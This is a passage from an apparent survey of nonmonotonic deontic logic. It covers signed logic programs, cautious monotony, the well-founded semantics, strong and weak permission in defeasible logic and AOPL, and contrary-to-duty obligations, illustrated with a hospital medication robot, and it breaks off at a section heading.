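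Maher gives a way to look for a signing. One marks any statement plus, then passes the mark along every arrow that touches the statement, in either direction, keeping it if the arrow is positive and flipping it if the arrow is negative. One repeats this from each newly marked statement until every connected statement has a mark, or until one of them receives both marks, in which case no signing exists. The time needed grows in proportion to the size of the program.

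The medication program fails this check. If "permitted(give)" is marked plus, then "prescribed" must be plus and "forbidden(give)" must be minus. The call rule has both of these as positive conditions, so "obliged(call_nurse)" would need both marks. This happens because a prescription counts towards both verdicts, while the prohibition counts towards the obligation to call the nurse and against the permission. But the rules that bear on a single verdict do have a signing, so one can check the program one verdict at a time. For the permission, one group contains "permitted(give)", "prescribed" and "desensitised", and the other contains "forbidden(give)" and "allergic".

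Turner (1993), in *A Monotonicity Theorem for Extended Logic Programs*, proved what a signing guarantees. Baral, in *Knowledge representation, reasoning and declarative problem solving with Answer sets*, states the result for a pair of programs, P and Q, that share a signing. Suppose that every rule in P with a conclusion in T also occurs in Q, perhaps with fewer conditions. Suppose also that every rule in Q with a conclusion in S occurs in P, perhaps with fewer conditions. Then:

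- every statement in T that follows from P also follows from Q;
- every statement in S that follows from Q also follows from P.

"Follows" here means that the statement is in every answer set. The simplest way to get from P to Q is to add facts from T. By the theorem, this removes no conclusion in T and adds no new one in S. This extends the parity test to programs with several answer sets.

The theorem also covers changes to the rules. Baral applies it to a standard puzzle about shooting a turkey. The program predicts that the turkey dies if the gun is loaded, but it cannot infer from a live turkey that the gun was unloaded. Baral adds four rules that allow this inference. In the signing, S contains the statements about exceptions to the rule that things stay as they are, and T contains the statements about what holds when. The new rules all have conclusions in T, so by the theorem the larger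 program keeps every conclusion the smaller one reached about the turkey and the gun. A hospital that extends its rules could use the same argument to show, without testing cases, that no permission is lost.

The guarantee is weaker for programs that use strong negation. Baral states only that conclusions in T survive, and only if the two programs meet an extra condition on the statements they mention. The guarantee about S can fail because added facts may produce both p and -p, which leaves no answer set. Every statement then follows, including those in S that should not have appeared.

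### Restricted monotonicity

In *Restricted Monotonicity*, Lifschitz (1993) asked when a nonmonotonic program ought to behave monotonically. Some programs describe a family of problems, with parameters that stand for possible assumptions about the case. Each added assumption narrows the class of situations that the program describes. Whatever is true throughout the original class is still true throughout the narrower one, so adding assumptions should never remove a conclusion.

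Baral gives the property a general form. Let R be the rules, let A be the conclusions of interest, and let Cn stand for "the consequences of". The rules satisfy restricted monotonicity if, for any two sets of parameters p and q with p ⊆ q,

Cn(R ∪ p) ∩ A ⊆ Cn(R ∪ q) ∩ A

Turner's theorem offers one way to prove that a program meets Lifschitz's standard of restricted monotonicity. For the conclusion "permitted(give)", the medication program meets this standard when the parameters are "prescribed" and "desensitised", but not when "allergic" is also a parameter.

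Lifschitz's reasoning explains this failure. Under the closed-world assumption, a fact base without "allergic" describes only patients without the allergy, not all patients. Adding "allergic" therefore makes it describe different patients instead of narrowing the description. When the property fails for a fact, the program has been using the absence of that fact as information, and a designer can ask whether anybody checked that the fact was false.

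### Cycles through negation

A signed program can contain cycles, as long as each crosses an even number of negations. Odd cycles fall outside everything described so far, and they are less exotic than they look. The constraints that Gupta and colleagues use for obligations are a case in point. This constraint forbids a night shift without supervision:

```
:- night, not supervised.
```

It is shorthand for a rule whose conclusion depends negatively on itself:

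```
bad :- night, not supervised, not bad.
```

If the medication program contains the constraint, adding "night" without "supervised" leaves no answer set. This affects every verdict, including the permission to give the drug, even though no path leads from that permission to "night". Answer-set semantics therefore does not satisfy the principle Apt and Bol call relevance, that the truth of a statement depends only on the part of the program it can reach.

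Odd cycles have a stranger effect when the new fact is something that the program already concluded. Consider these four rules:

```
b :- not c.
c :- not b.
a :- not a.
a :- b.
```

The first two rules create a choice between b and c. For the candidate {a, b}, the reduct deletes the rules for "c" and "a" that have a negated condition, keeps "a :- b", and turns the first rule into the fact b. Its least model is {a, b}, so the candidate is an answer set. For {a, c}, the reduct contains only the fact c and the rule "a :- b". Its least model is {c}, so the candidate fails. The candidate {c} also fails, because "a :- not a" then yields a. The only answer set is therefore {a, b}, so both a and b follow from the program.

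Suppose a, which already follows from the program, is now added as a fact. The set {a, b} remains an answer set, but {a, c} becomes one as well, since a no longer needs support from b. Because b is missing from {a, c}, it no longer follows from the program.

An ethical reading makes this look less irrational. The rule "a :- not a" acts as a constraint that a must hold. Suppose a means that a duty is fulfilled, and b is the only available way to fulfill it. The original program derives a from b, and it selects b only because the other choice would leave a without support. Adding a as a fact records that the duty is already fulfilled, so a is supported without b and b becomes optional.

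### Cautious monotony

The property that fails here is cautious monotony, or cautious monotonicity. In symbols, with Γ for the information at hand and ⊢ for "yields the conclusion":

if Γ ⊢ A and Γ ⊢ B, then Γ ∪ {A} ⊢ B

Cautious monotonicity means that adding something one has already concluded to the assumptions does not remove any other conclusion. Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor's *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics* traces the property to Dov Gabbay, who asked what minimum a system must satisfy to count as a nonmonotonic logic. Gabbay proposed this property together with reflexivity, which means that assumptions count as conclusions, and cut, which means that adding a conclusion to the assumptions yields no new conclusions. Answer sets do not meet this minimum.

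Conclusions that hold in every answer set of a program satisfy cut, which means that adding one of them to the program as a fact never produces new conclusions. Turner points out in *Order-Consistent Programs are Cautiously Monotonic* that an answer set containing *a* remains an answer set when *a* is added as a fact. Adding a conclusion can therefore create answer sets but not eliminate any, so existing conclusions may be lost.

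Turner repeats a shorter counterexample by Jürgen Dix. With names chosen to suit a robot that visits patients, it reads:

```
permitted(enter) :- not forbidden(enter).
forbidden(enter) :- announced, not permitted(enter).
announced        :- permitted(enter).
```

In the only answer set, the robot may enter and somebody has announced its visit, so the robot concludes both. A message then confirms the announcement. This creates a second answer set, in which entering is forbidden, so the permission no longer follows. The second answer set was impossible before the message because the prohibition required an announcement, which could be derived only from the permission.

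Turner also proved that this cannot happen in a finite program in which no statement depends on itself through an odd number of negations. Adding a conclusion to such a program as a fact does not change its answer sets. Both counterexamples violate this condition. In the robot's rules, a path leads from the permission to the prohibition, then to the announcement and back to the permission, crossing one negation. Infinite programs need a stronger condition, and Turner gives an infinite program that meets the simpler one but still loses a conclusion.

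The medication program has no cycles, so entering its conclusions as facts does not change its current verdicts. Suppose the robot derives "forbidden(give)" from an allergy and a clerk copies the prohibition into the fact base. If someone later adds "desensitised", the permission does not return, because the prohibition is now a fact and no longer depends on the allergy.

### The well-founded semantics

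Reading the same rules under the well-founded semantics also secures cautious monotony. This semantics gives every program exactly one model, in which each statement is true, false or unknown. The computation starts with an empty guess, forms the reduct as in the test for answer sets, and takes the reduct's least model as the next guess. An empty guess blocks no rules, so the first result contains everything that could be derivable. Using that result as the guess blocks as many rules as possible, so the next result contains only what is certain. The two steps are repeated until neither result changes. Statements in the smaller set are then true, those outside the larger set are false, and the rest are unknown.

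For the four-rule program, the larger set is {a, b, c} and the smaller set is empty, so all three statements are unknown. Adding the fact a makes a true and leaves b and c unknown. No conclusion is lost, because b was never true under the well-founded semantics.

Apt and Bol report a theorem by Dix that the well-founded semantics satisfies rationality, a stronger property than cautious monotony. Under rationality, a new fact can remove a conclusion only if the program had concluded that the fact was false, so a fact whose status was unknown removes nothing. Adding "allergic" can remove the permission because the program had concluded that the patient was not allergic.

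Dix (1995) classified other semantics by the same properties. Both the semantics for stratified programs and a three-valued version of Clark's completion are rational and satisfy cautious monotony and cut. The regular semantics lacks at least one of those last two properties.

The well-founded semantics pays for its stability by concluding less. Apt and Bol give the following example:

```
p :- not q.
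q :- not p.
r :- p.
r :- q.
```

The program has two answer sets, one with p and one with q, and both contain r. Under the well-founded semantics, r is unknown, because neither p nor q is certain and the method does not reason by cases. If p and q stand for two treatments and r for a duty to inform the family, an agent that uses this semantics does not derive the duty, although either treatment would give rise to it. For stratified programs, both semantics give the same verdicts. Turner, citing a result by Phan Minh Dung, adds that for signed programs the statements that appear in every answer set are exactly those that the well-founded semantics makes true.

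### Permitted in all answer sets or in some

After the announcement, one of the robot's answer sets permits entry and the other forbids it. What the robot may do then depends on whether it uses cautious or brave reasoning. *Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (Brewka, Niemelä and Truszczyński, 2007) calls these sceptical and credulous inference. In one example, professors normally teach, department chairs normally do not, and Jones is both. There are two acceptable sets of beliefs, one in which Jones teaches and one in which she doesn't. Sceptical inference accepts neither conclusion, and credulous inference accepts both. If a strict rule that no chair teaches replaces the default about chairs, only the set in which Jones doesn't teach remains.

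For the robot, cautious reasoning derives neither the permission nor the prohibition, so the verdict is undetermined. Brave reasoning derives both, so it cannot guide the robot's action. Brave reasoning makes more sense when the answer sets represent alternative plans from which the agent may choose, because "permitted in some answer set" then means that at least one acceptable plan includes the action. If the answer sets represent different views of what the facts or rules require, a permission that appears in only one of them depends on the other view being wrong.

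Weak permission complicates the choice because it holds whenever the system fails to derive a prohibition. Suppose a designer asks the solver whether every answer set forbids entry and treats "no" as permission. The query uses cautious reasoning, but the robot enters if even one answer set lacks the prohibition, so the permission is in effect brave. To be careful about acting, the system should look for a prohibition in any answer set and for a permission in all of them.

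Under either policy, a fact can reverse a verdict by changing which answer sets exist. In Ganascia's Aristotelian program, adding the statement that a lie is better than a murder changes lying from a brave conclusion to a cautious one, while the message about the announcement changes a cautious permission to a brave one.

### Searching for the smallest reversal

Where the graph leaves a reversal open, a solver can look for the fewest added facts that produce one. Answer set programming suits this search well. To find what would withdraw the permission from a robot that knows only of a prescription, one adds these lines to the medication program and its fact base:

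```
{ allergic; desensitised; nurse_told }.
:- permitted(give).
#minimize { 1,a : allergic; 1,d : desensitised; 1,n : nurse_told }.
```

The line in braces lets the solver add any of the three facts or none. The constraint rejects every answer set that still contains the permission, and the last line minimises the number of added facts. The solver returns only "allergic". If the fact base already contains "prescribed", "allergic" and "desensitised", the solver finds no solution, so no further fact from the list can withdraw the permission.

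Parity reduces this work if the program is stratified and no candidate fact has mixed paths to the permission. Facts with even parity can then be ignored, because adding them cannot remove the permission. If the permission survives the addition of all the odd facts at once, it also survives any selection of them, so one run is enough to tell whether the candidate facts can reverse the verdict. If it does not survive, one can take the odd facts away one at a time and put back any whose removal restores the permission. The facts that remain reverse the verdict together, and none of them is superfluous.

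That set need not be the smallest. Suppose a prohibition has ten conditions, each of which several facts could satisfy, and some facts satisfy more than one. Choosing the fewest facts that satisfy all ten is the hitting set problem, which is NP-complete. A proposed solution is easy to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Finding a smallest reversing set is therefore NP-hard even for a stratified program with a single "not". With mixed paths, just deciding whether any reversing set exists is NP-complete, because any satisfiability problem in propositional logic can be encoded as a choice of which facts to add.

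These are worst cases, and reversals that need only a few added facts can be found quickly. With 40 candidate facts, there are 10,700 ways to add one, two or three of them, and checking each takes little time if the program is stratified.

Even the individual checks are harder when a program can have several answer sets. As Marek notes, deciding whether a statement follows under the answer-set semantics is co-NP-complete, while the stratified and well-founded semantics need only polynomial time. The effect on the search depends on the direction of the reversal. To withdraw a cautious permission, the solver can use a single search to find added facts and one answer set without the permission. To create a cautious permission, it must find facts that put the permission in every answer set, a problem that is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, the class one level above NP. A practical procedure alternates between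 two searches, where one generates a set of facts and the other checks for an answer set that lacks the permission. The procedure must also reject any set of facts that leaves the program with no answer set.

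## What kinds of permission are there, and which can new facts remove?

In the medication program, the permission to give the drug is strong because a rule grants it, while the permission not to call the nurse is weak because it exists only because there is no duty to call. The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright drew this distinction.

Permission is usually defined as the absence of a contrary obligation, but this covers only weak permission. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012) point out in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* that the definition fits badly with a building-site sign that reads "No admittance. Authorised personnel only". The sign states a prohibition and also exempts some people from it.

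Criminal law has its own rule for weak permission, *nullum crimen sine lege* ("no crime without a law"), which applies the closed-world assumption to prohibitions. *Deontic Argumentation* (Governatori and Rotolo, 2025) describes it as a closure rule, under which criminal law permits whatever it doesn't explicitly prohibit.

The legal philosophers Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin doubted that there are two kinds of permission. They argued that permission has only one prescriptive sense, and that "weak" and "strong" merely describe how a permission arises within a system of norms. On this view, calling an action weakly permitted means that the system has a gap and nobody has permitted the action. This matters when reading a machine's log, because the entry "permitted" may mean either that the rule-writers decided to allow the action or that they never considered it.

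Governatori and colleagues keep the distinction because some permissions make sense only as exceptions to an existing prohibition, while others exist because there is no prohibition. But whether a permission is strong or weak does not determine whether new facts can remove it. For example, "Permitted(give)" is a strong permission, but adding the fact "allergic" removes it.

### Proving that there is no obligation

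Governatori and colleagues work in defeasible logic, where exceptions come from competing rules instead of "not" conditions. A theory consists of facts, rules and a superiority relation, which ranks some conflicting rules above others. There are three types of rule:

- "a =>O b" makes b obligatory when a holds, unless something defeats the rule;
- "a =>P b" makes b permitted on the same terms;
- "a ~> b" is a defeater, which can block a conclusion contrary to b but cannot establish b.

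For example, a defeater can release premium customers with special orders from the duty to pay within seven days without replacing it with another duty.

A rule applies if the fact base contains all its factual conditions and the logic has already established any conditions about obligations or permissions. If a factual condition is missing, the logic discards the rule. The closed-world assumption therefore still applies, even though no rule contains a "not".

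An obligation to do q holds if it is given as a fact. Otherwise the logic can prove it, written +∂O q, only under these conditions:

1. No fact directly contradicts the obligation.
2. At least one applicable obligation rule supports q.
3. Every rule that supports -q is either discarded or weaker than some applicable rule that supports q. Only an obligation rule can beat a permissive rule or a defeater in this way.

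The logic can also prove that q cannot be derived as an obligation, written −∂O q. Leaving aside obligations given as facts, this happens if every obligation rule for q is discarded or if some applicable rule for -q remains unbeaten. Governatori and colleagues define q as weakly permitted when the theory proves −∂O -q.

This is stricter than negation as failure. Suppose the only rule about entering a room is that entering is forbidden if entering is forbidden. In a logic program, the least model contains no prohibition, so "not forbidden(enter)" holds and entering is weakly permitted. In defeasible logic, refuting the prohibition requires first discarding the rule, and discarding the rule requires first refuting the prohibition. Neither step can come first, so entering is neither forbidden nor weakly permitted. The stricter test still takes little computing time, since the time needed to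 compute all conclusions grows only linearly with the size of the theory.

### Three forms of permission

Governatori and colleagues illustrate weak permission with two rules about a park:

```
r1: park, vehicle   =>O -enter
r2: park, emergency =>O enter
```

If the only fact is "park", both rules are discarded, so one may enter and one may stay out. Adding "vehicle" triggers the prohibition, which removes the weak permission to enter. When an act is weakly permitted only because no prohibition applies, any fact that triggers an unopposed prohibition of that act removes the permission.

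A rule-writer who wants a sturdier permission needs an exception, but an obligation rule works poorly as an exception. For example, U-turns might be banned at traffic lights except where a sign allows them. If the exception is written as an obligation and neither rule outranks the other, a U-turn is only weakly permitted. If the exception outranks the ban, drivers who see the sign are obliged to make a U-turn.

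Defeaters and permissive rules avoid this. In another of the examples, private cars are banned on weekends with high air pollution, and the exception for emergencies can take either form:

```
r1:  weekend, pollution =>O -use_car
r2:  weekend, emergency ~>  use_car
r2': emergency          =>P use_car
```

The defeater r2 only blocks the ban, while r2' also supports the conclusion that driving is permitted. Otherwise they behave alike. Both compete with obligation rules but not with permissive ones, so a person can have explicit permission both to drive and not to drive. Governatori and colleagues show that a small change in the definitions lets defeaters establish strong permissions too.

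Suppose there is an emergency, and the facts "weekend" and "pollution" then trigger the ban. The proof conditions give these results:

| Rule in favour of driving | Ban is weaker | Ranking unknown | Ban is stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| defeater | weakly permitted | weakly permitted | forbidden |
| permissive rule | strongly permitted | weakly permitted | forbidden |

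When the ranking is unknown, the new facts remove the strong permission but leave a weak one. This is because proving a strong permission requires a stronger rule against every applicable prohibition, while one unbeaten opposing rule is enough to refute a prohibition and leave a weak permission. Every strong permission in this logic is also a weak one, so a fact that removes the weak permission removes both. The reverse does not hold, which makes strong permission easier to lose.

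A new fact can also remove a permission by triggering a stronger rule. If the city bans all driving during a smog alarm and ranks this ban above the exception for emergencies, the fact "smog_alarm" makes driving forbidden on a polluted weekend when it was previously weakly permitted. Facts that trigger only weaker prohibitions or other permissions don't remove a permission granted by a permissive rule.

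Some permissions cannot be removed by adding facts, because they already override the only prohibition. Governatori and colleagues formalise a section of Australia's consumer credit law that bans credit activities without a licence. They write the ban as a rule with no conditions, and a stronger permissive rule exempts licence holders. Under those two rules, once "licence" is in the fact base, only deleting it can withdraw the permission.

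A new fact can also replace one permission with another. The logic allows a permissive rule to list several permissions in order of preference. A later permission takes effect only if the theory refutes all the earlier ones. In an example based on the Italian constitution, a public institution may depart from formal equality to favour a disabled man in hiring or, failing that, a woman who is not disabled. If the man turns out to have a conviction that bars him from public employment, that prohibition defeats the permission to hire him, and the permission to hire the woman takes effect.

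### Permitted because two duties conflict

When an ambulance is at the park gate, the facts are "park", "vehicle" and "emergency". Both park rules now apply, with r1 requiring the driver to stay out and r2 requiring the driver to enter. Neither has priority, so each rule blocks the other and both duties are refuted. The driver therefore has a weak permission to enter and a weak permission to stay out, although each action breaks one of the rules.

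Answer set programs give a different result, as Governatori (2024), in *Weak Permission is not Well-Founded, Grounded and Stable*, proved. If the two duties were derived unconditionally, a constraint against contradictory duties would leave the program without an answer set. The rules therefore have to let each duty block the other:

```
obliged(enter)      :- not obliged(stay_out).
obliged(stay_out)   :- not obliged(enter).
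weak_perm(enter)    :- not obliged(stay_out).
weak_perm(stay_out) :- not obliged(enter).
```

One answer set contains the duty and the weak permission to enter, and the other contains the duty and the weak permission to stay out. None of these four statements holds under cautious reasoning, and all four are unknown under the well-founded semantics, because the program evaluates "not obliged(stay_out)" inside each answer set. Defeasible logic first establishes that neither duty is provable, then grants the permissions. A designer can get the same effect from a solver by collecting the duties that appear in every answer set, then treating an action as weakly permitted if no collected duty excludes it.

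The choice matters when a permission is a condition of another rule. Governatori takes an example from 2019, when the Italian government banned the rescue ship Sea Watch 3 from rescuing migrants in Italy's contiguous zone. The ban conflicts with maritime law, which requires a ship to assist a nearby vessel in distress. In his formalisation, another rule says that if a ship is permitted not to assist, it must alert the authorities and keep clear of the area. Suppose the Sea Watch 3 alerts the authorities but stays and helps. If the conflict yields a weak permission not to assist, the ship has broken its duty to keep clear, but if the conflict yields no permission, the ship never had that duty.

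The wording of the further rule can matter as much as the semantics. In the 2012 logic, a weak permission does not satisfy a condition that something is permitted, but it does satisfy a condition that the contrary is not obligatory. A rule for ships "not obliged to assist" would therefore apply to the Sea Watch 3, but a rule for ships "permitted not to assist" would not. Few people drafting a regulation would expect this difference. Governatori and colleagues offer an optional change to the definitions that would make both rules apply.

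Governatori and Rotolo extend the problem to a chain of norms. Two unranked norms conflict over an action a. A third norm makes c obligatory if both a and its omission are permitted, and it overrides a fourth norm that forbids c. The grounded semantics is a cautious method that accepts an argument only if accepted arguments defend it against every attack. Under this semantics, the permissions never take effect and c is forbidden. If the conflict produces two weak permissions, the third norm applies and c is obligatory. Governatori and Rotolo think the weak permissions should count and propose a new semantics that supports them.

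Whether an agent should act on such a permission is a separate question. One argument for doing so comes from the burden of proof in court. A plaintiff who alleges a duty has to justify the claim, and Governatori and Rotolo note that a defendant might answer it by showing that the failure to act was weakly permitted. That is a good reason not to punish someone after the event, but a weaker reason for choosing an action beforehand. The ambulance driver has to enter or stay out, and a permission to do either doesn't help the driver choose. It also obscures the fact that a ranking, if one existed, would probably make one of the actions wrong.

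In the Sea Watch case, scholars debated the proper course of action, but an Italian tribunal later held that maritime law prevailed over the decree. With the norms ranked this way, assistance is obligatory and the weak permission not to assist disappears, even though the facts have not changed. A ship that had relied on that permission and sailed away would have left people in distress it was obliged to help.

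An agent can at least tell the two situations apart, because the proof that an action is weakly permitted shows whether every prohibition was discarded or an applicable one was merely blocked. It seems reasonable to act freely when every prohibition was discarded, as in the empty park, and to treat a blocked prohibition as a sign that the ranking is missing and that someone with authority should provide it. In an emergency there may be no time to ask, so the rule-writers should settle foreseeable conflicts in advance.

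### Permissions that limit later prohibitions

Permissions can also restrict what a rule-maker may forbid in future. David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre studied this in input/output logic, where a norm is a pair (a, x), meaning that x is obligatory if a holds. Let G be the set of obligations, P the set of explicit permissions, and out(G) everything that follows from G. In the form that Governatori and colleagues give, there are three notions of permission:

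- x is negatively permitted under a if (a, ¬x) is not in out(G);
- x is statically permitted under a if (a, x) is in out(G ∪ {(c, d)}) for some permission (c, d) in P;
- x is dynamically permitted under a if (c, ¬d) is in out(G ∪ {(a, ¬x)}) for some permission (c, d) in P.

Negative permission is the same as weak permission. A static permission follows from an explicit permission together with the existing obligations. An action is dynamically permitted if a new ban on it would forbid something that the code explicitly permits.

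Suppose a hospital's code explicitly permits a supervised robot to give a prescribed drug. A new ban on giving prescribed drugs would contradict the code, because it would also cover supervised robots. Giving the drug is therefore dynamically permitted under the condition "prescribed", meaning that the hospital cannot coherently ban it in every case where it is prescribed.

In the standard versions of input/output logic, whatever follows under a condition still follows when more facts are added to the condition. New facts can therefore remove a negative permission by creating a prohibition, but they can never remove a static permission. This durability is of limited use because a static permission can coexist with a prohibition on the same act. If the code permits giving a prescribed drug and forbids giving it to allergic patients, then giving the drug to an allergic patient with a prescription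 is both statically permitted and forbidden, and the definitions do not settle which should prevail.

Dynamic permissions, by contrast, can disappear when facts are added, because they hold only where a ban would conflict with an explicit permission. If the robot is unsupervised, giving the drug is not dynamically permitted, since a ban limited to unsupervised robots would leave the explicit permission intact.

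Governatori and colleagues also report a later notion, exemption, which applies where the code contains a prohibition that conflicts with an explicit permission unless someone removes the prohibition. *Permissive and regulative norms in deontic logic* (Olszewski, Parent and van der Torre, 2023) extends the original account of permission to the whole family of input/output logics.

Defeasible logic protects permissions less strictly. A rule-maker may add a prohibition that conflicts with a permissive rule or a defeater. If neither is ranked above the other, the new prohibition can reduce a strong permission to a weak one, but the logic cannot derive the prohibition while the permissive rule or defeater applies. The rule-maker must also declare the prohibition stronger for the logic to derive it.

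### Strong and weak compliance in AOPL

AOPL, the Authorization and Obligation Policy Language, brings several of these ideas into answer set programming. Michael Gelfond and Jorge Lobo introduced it in 2008 to specify what an agent in a changing environment may and must do. A policy can contain strict rules, default rules (marked "normally") and preferences between defaults. AOPL expresses a prohibition with strong negation, as "-permitted", which distinguishes it from the lack of a permission.

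Inclezan (2023), in *An ASP Framework for the Refinement of Authorization and Obligation Policies*, discusses Gelfond and Lobo's example of a military policy. An officer may not command a mission that the same officer authorised, but a colonel may. With shortened names, the policy is:

```
d1: normally -permitted(command) if authorised
d2: normally  permitted(command) if colonel
prefer(d2, d1)
```

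The translation into a logic program gives each default two escape clauses, one for exceptions and one for the opposite conclusion:

```
-permitted(command) :- authorised, not ab(d1), not permitted(command).
permitted(command)  :- colonel, not ab(d2), not -permitted(command).
ab(d1)              :- colonel.
```

The last line implements the preference by making every colonel an exception to d1. If the fact base contains only "authorised", the program derives that the officer may not command. Adding "colonel" blocks d1, and the program derives the permission instead.

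If both statements were strict instead, the program would have no answer set once a colonel had authorised the mission. In AOPL, no new fact can remove a strict authorisation, because its rule contains no "not". A strict authorisation overrides a default prohibition, but a conflicting strict prohibition makes the policy inconsistent.

Gelfond and Lobo grade an action by what the policy entails. An action is strongly compliant if the policy entails that it is permitted, weakly compliant if the policy does not entail that it is forbidden, and non-compliant if the policy entails that it is forbidden. Without the preference in the example, a colonel who has not authorised the mission is strongly compliant in commanding it. Adding "authorised" lets each default block the other, which gives two answer sets, one with the permission and one with the prohibition. The policy then entails neither, so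 commanding the mission is only weakly compliant. As with the unranked ban on driving, the new fact removes the strong permission and leaves the weak one. The results agree because, in AOPL, a policy entails a prohibition only if the prohibition holds in every answer set.

Weak compliance can therefore mean either that the policy doesn't cover the action or that its rules conflict. Inclezan calls these cases underspecification and ambiguity, and built a framework that tells them apart. It identifies the rules responsible and links each to the sentence it encodes in the original policy, so the policy's author can see what to repair. An AOPL state specifies every relevant property of the world as true or false, so underspecification comes from a gap in the rules, not a missing fact.

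Gelfond and Lobo left open how authorisations interact with obligations. Suppose a fourth sentence requires officers to command a mission if a superior orders it. An officer who authorised the mission and then receives the order must command it and may not. Meyer and Inclezan (2021), in *APIA*, added constraints that rule out such contradictions, and they also changed the translation of defaults. A default permission now contains an extra condition:

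```
permitted(a) :- not -permitted(a), not obl(neg(a)).
```

If a fact triggers a duty to refrain from action *a*, it now withdraws the default permission to do *a*. Under the old translation, the same fact would have left the constrained program without an answer set. A strict permission does not depend on the absence of such a duty, so the fact still makes the policy inconsistent.

Meyer and Inclezan let whoever controls the agent decide whether it may act on weak permissions. The controller can require plans in which every action is known to be permitted, or let the agent fall back on actions that are merely not forbidden when no such plan exists. Some settings also tolerate forbidden actions. The choice is explicit, but one setting covers both kinds of weak compliance. A controller who would let the agent act where the policy is silent might not want it to act where the rules conflict,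 and would need Inclezan's distinction to separate the two cases.

### Permissions that no new norm can remove

*A logic for default deontic reasoning* treats a permission as a rule with a condition, a conclusion and a list of constraints that can stop it from applying. Every obligation rule also counts as a permission rule, so whatever is obligatory is permitted. In the logic of Governatori and colleagues, only a permissive rule or a defeater can produce a strong permission, so an obligation rule cannot.

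The 2025 logic is credulous. It builds sets of conclusions, called extensions, by applying as many rules as it can without contradiction. Like brave reasoning, it accepts any conclusion that appears in at least one extension. The stated reason is that a sceptical agent would discard viable obligations too early.

If the facts stay the same, adding a norm therefore never removes a permission, since every extension of the old system is contained in some extension of the new one. Suppose a hospital permits its robot to give prescribed drugs and later forbids giving drugs at night. At night, one extension contains the permission and another contains the prohibition. The logic accepts both, so the permission survives as a conclusion, but the robot gets no clear instruction.

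Facts can remove permissions even here. If the permission to give the drug has the constraint that the patient is not allergic, the fact "allergic" prevents the rule from applying in any extension. The hospital would likewise have to add a constraint to the permission itself to make the night-time ban effective. In the medication program, by contrast, the prohibition can be a separate rule, so the hospital can add another ground for prohibition without editing the permission rule.

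With an additional inference rule, the 2025 logic can also derive a positive permission from a prohibition with an exception and the fact that the exception holds. In the medication program, by contrast, "desensitised" only removes the prohibition, and another rule has to grant the permission. A similar addition lets the logic derive dynamic permissions. In the example, a code permits free expression, and another norm implies that anyone forbidden to print certain religious cartoons is forbidden to express themselves freely. When someone adds a ban on the cartoons, the logic derives a permission to print them, because the ban would cancel the explicit permission for free expression.

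For the ambulance at the park gate, the credulous approach accepts both the duty to enter and the duty to stay out, while defeasible logic accepts neither. Both approaches permit either action. Ranking the norms would resolve the conflict, but according to the paper, ranked versions of its extensions lose the guarantee about new norms, so a rule-maker could withdraw a permission by adding a stronger prohibition.

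## How does a withdrawn duty differ from a broken one?

A driver who ought not to speed may have been speeding to prevent a disaster, or may just have been speeding. Either fact changes what the driver should do now, but only the driver with no disaster to prevent has broken a rule. Van der Torre and Tan, in *An Update Semantics for Prima Facie Obligations*, call the task of telling these cases apart the diagnostic problem. They state it with three norms and a fact:

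1. Speeding is forbidden.
2. Speeding is required if it may avert a disaster.
3. Anyone who speeds must do so safely.
4. The driver is speeding, but safely.

Norm 2 cancels the ban on speeding if a disaster threatens. Norm 3 is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which arises when someone violates another obligation. It leaves the ban in force, so a driver who speeds safely for no good reason still has to pay the fine.

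Van der Torre and Tan (1995) had already named the two effects in *Cancelling and overshadowing*. In overridden defeasibility, another conditional obligation cancels the duty. In factual defeasibility, a violation overshadows the duty, which remains in force but no longer guides the agent's actions.

Some duties are outweighed without being cancelled. The philosopher W. D. Ross called a duty prima facie if it binds unless a weightier one conflicts with it. Someone who has promised to attend a birthday party should miss it to save a drowning child, but the promise still has some moral weight, so the rescue is right but not ideal. If an even stronger duty rules out the rescue but not the party, the duty to attend returns. In contrast, when a genuine exception to a rule applies, none of the duty remains.

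The logic in *An Update Semantics* separates these cases by comparing possible worlds in pairs. The ban makes any world without speeding better than any world with it, at strength 1. The disaster norm reverses this ranking at strength 2, but only among worlds where a disaster threatens. The safety norm ranks safe speeding above reckless speeding. It cannot conflict with the ban because it does not rank speeding against not speeding. A driver has violated a duty if every world still open to the driver has a better alternative that the driver's act has ruled out.

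Without a threat, every world in which the driver speeds safely has a better alternative, so the driver has violated the ban. If there is a threat the driver could not control, the alternatives without speeding are worse, so the speeding is an exception to the ban. If the driver could have prevented the threat, worlds without the threat also count as alternatives. The speeding is then a violation again, which prevents an agent from excusing itself by creating the emergency.

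### Chisholm's paradox

The standard test for contrary-to-duty reasoning comes from Roderick Chisholm, who published it in 1963:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He does not go.

All four sentences can be true together, but standard deontic logic derives a contradiction from them. Sentences 1 and 2 imply a duty to tell the neighbours, and sentences 3 and 4 imply a duty not to tell them.

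Van der Torre and Tan classify the paradox as a case of factual defeasibility. The duty to tell depends on the assumption that Jones goes, so it lapses when he stays at home. The duty to go does not lapse. Jones has broken it, and the duty not to tell applies as a result.

A duty that nobody can now fulfil is still useful because, as Parent (2026) points out in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics*, checking whether somebody broke a duty presupposes that the duty holds. Parent traces this point to Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot, who raised it in 1996 against logics in which a duty disappears once someone violates it. In their example, a holiday cottage must have no fence, and if it has one, the fence must be white. If the logic stops deriving the ban as soon as a fence goes up, nothing shows that the owner has broken a rule.

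The rule about white fences is easily mistaken for an exception to the ban, because it conflicts with the ban and has a more specific condition, and many nonmonotonic logics let a more specific rule defeat a more general one. Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, use a version that also has a real exception, allowing a fence if the cottage is by the sea. A fence by the sea may be any colour because no duty has been breached. A white fence inland still breaches the ban, although it is better than a red one.

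A logic can also make the opposite error and treat an exception as a breach. In an example Parent takes from John Horty, etiquette forbids eating with one's fingers but requires it for asparagus. In many deontic logics, a duty holds under a condition if people fulfil it in all the best worlds that meet the condition. So nobody eats with their fingers in the best worlds overall, but everybody does in the best worlds with asparagus. The best worlds overall therefore contain no asparagus, and the logic derives a duty not to serve it. Parent avoids this by ranking worlds separately by how good and how normal they are.

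### Coding a violation as an exception

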